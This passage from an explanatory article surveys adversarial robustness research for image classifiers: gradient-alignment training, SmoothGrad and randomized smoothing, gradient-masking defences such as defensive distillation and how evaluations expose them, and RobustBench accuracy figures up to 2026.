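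The target directions came from four sources. Three of the directions point from the current image towards a representative of the class: an arbitrary training image, the average of all the training images in the class, or the nearest image from a sample of the class. The fourth is computed with a diffusion model, by taking the direction that makes the image more typical of the class and subtracting the direction that makes it more typical of images in general. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the direction in which the probability of the class rises fastest.

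The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 norm 0.5 | Max norm 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards one training image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
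| Adversarial training, L2 norm | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, max norm | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Changing the direction of the gradient thus makes a network much more robust. Robustness also rose as Ganz and colleagues gave the alignment term more weight. The linear example shows how a term that doesn't depend on the gradient's length can increase robustness, since a classifier without noise weights is robust at any scale. In a deep network, though, the term may also have shrunk the gradient relative to the scores for other reasons.

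Aiming the gradient at one photograph per class raised robust accuracy from 0% to 46.63% under the L2 limit, even though a single photograph of a ship contains much that has nothing to do with ships. Robustness therefore does not require a gradient that accurately describes the class. It may be enough that the gradient consists of smooth patterns from real images instead of pixel-level noise. If the gradient of every class score pointed exactly from the image to that class's representative, each score would depend only on the distance between the two. The network would then compare images with stored templates, much like the RBF networks whose confidence fell under Goodfellow and colleagues' attack.

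All the aligned ResNet-18s lost 12 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, so the method removed more than noise. When Ganz and colleagues used the diffusion targets to train a vision transformer from scratch, its accuracy rose from 80.51% to 85.75%. Its robust accuracy rose from 0.87% to 61.02% under the L2 limit and from 0.01% to 22.1% under the max norm. This is better evidence that the noise is harmful, because the network became more robust without losing accuracy. But the transformer trained without these targets was rather inaccurate for CIFAR-10 and probably overfitted its training images.

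In a related experiment on ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to concentrate its gradients on the edges in each image. This made the network significantly more robust, although they did not explicitly penalise the size of the gradient. Causation therefore seems to run both ways, since shrinking the gradient cleans it and cleaning it makes the network more robust.

### Smoothing only the picture of the gradient

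Researchers may filter the input gradient, as Muzellec and colleagues did, or use SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients computed on many noisy copies of the image, to get a clearer picture of which pixels influenced a network's answer. Neither method changes the network's weights, its answers or the image's distance from the decision boundary, and an attacker can still use the raw gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that smoothing away the noise in background pixels may hide a real sensitivity to them.

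Randomized smoothing does nearly the same averaging as SmoothGrad, but it protects the network because it also averages the network's answers. Let F(x) be the average of a score f over noisy copies of x. The gradient of F is the average of the gradients of f, so SmoothGrad shows the gradient of F. Using F to classify images gives a less sensitive classifier with a clean gradient. Using SmoothGrad while still classifying with f doesn't change the classifier, because the clean gradient belongs to F.

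### Defences that hide the gradient

Defensive distillation hides the gradient from an attacker without making the network less sensitive. It trains a network with its class scores divided by a large number, called the temperature, and omits the division when the network is in use. Ross and Doshi-Velez used a temperature of 50, so two scores that differ by 2 during training differ by 100 in use. The probability of the wrong class is then about e^(−100), and the computer rounds the probability of the right class to exactly 1. The loss gradient becomes zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

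On two of the three image datasets that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested, FGSM examples made against distilled networks were usually identical to the original images. But when they made perturbations against another network and applied them to the distilled networks, these were no more robust than undefended networks, and often less robust. An attack aimed at a chosen wrong class also worked, because the gradient of that class's loss does not vanish. As in the linear example, multiplying all the scores by 50 changes the size of the gradient but does not move the decision boundaries.

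Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' measurements suggest that extreme confidence also hides the gradient by accident in ordinary networks, as it may have done in Haldar and colleagues' long training runs. A ten-step PGD attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 failed on 0.25% of images. The L1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack nevertheless reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

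Other defences hid the gradient with randomness or with steps that have no useful derivative. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed how to get round such defences, for example by replacing a step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation. The attacker only needs a direction that leads to a misclassification, which can come from an approximation, another network or trying many small changes. AutoAttack exposes many of these weak defences because it uses several loss functions and an attack that needs no gradient.

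RobustBench lists several defences that failed under such tests. One, k-Winners-Take-All, scored 18.50% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a longer set of attacks. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, which regularize the network's Jacobian (the table of input gradients for all class scores), scored only 0.26%. Regularizing the gradient therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and results from weak attacks are poor evidence that a method worked. Researchers are automating the search for hidden gradients, and a check in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected 11 of 12 known cases.

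The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most resistant CIFAR-10 network is also partly an effect of this kind. Its designers started with an adversarially trained network, whose robust accuracy was 73.71%, and added an operation that suppresses small variations in its features. The modified network seemed more robust under AutoAttack. But when attackers replaced the operation with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

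### Gradients on new images

Real reductions in the gradient also carry over only partly to new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a gap between gradients on training and test images, and adversarial training did not remove it. They relate this to an earlier claim that learning to be robust takes more data than learning to be accurate.

Later experiments support the claim. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images from a diffusion model, then tested it with 40-step PGD at 8/255.

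| Training images | Unaltered test images | Under PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 77.16% | 56.85% | 20.3 points |
| 90% generated | 94.40% | 73.77% | 20.6 points |

The network had the same design and number of inputs in both cases, so much of its earlier vulnerability came from too little data. But the extra images raised both accuracies by about 17 points, so the difference between them stayed almost the same.

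### Robust accuracy in 2026

The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained with 300 million generated images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The table compares its accuracy with RobustBench's leading results for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and with the leading ImageNet results reported by Bunzel.

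| Images | ε | Unaltered images | Under attack | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.6 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7 points |

The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high, because the network includes the same added operation that inflated the CIFAR-10 result. Wu, Song and colleagues' largest transformer, which is not in the CIFAR-10 ranking, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images, a gap of 20.8 points.

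RobustBench gives the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues an accuracy of 44.04% under attack, compared with 87.14% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Researchers have since closed slightly more than half of that 43-point gap. An ordinarily trained network in the same ranking classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack.
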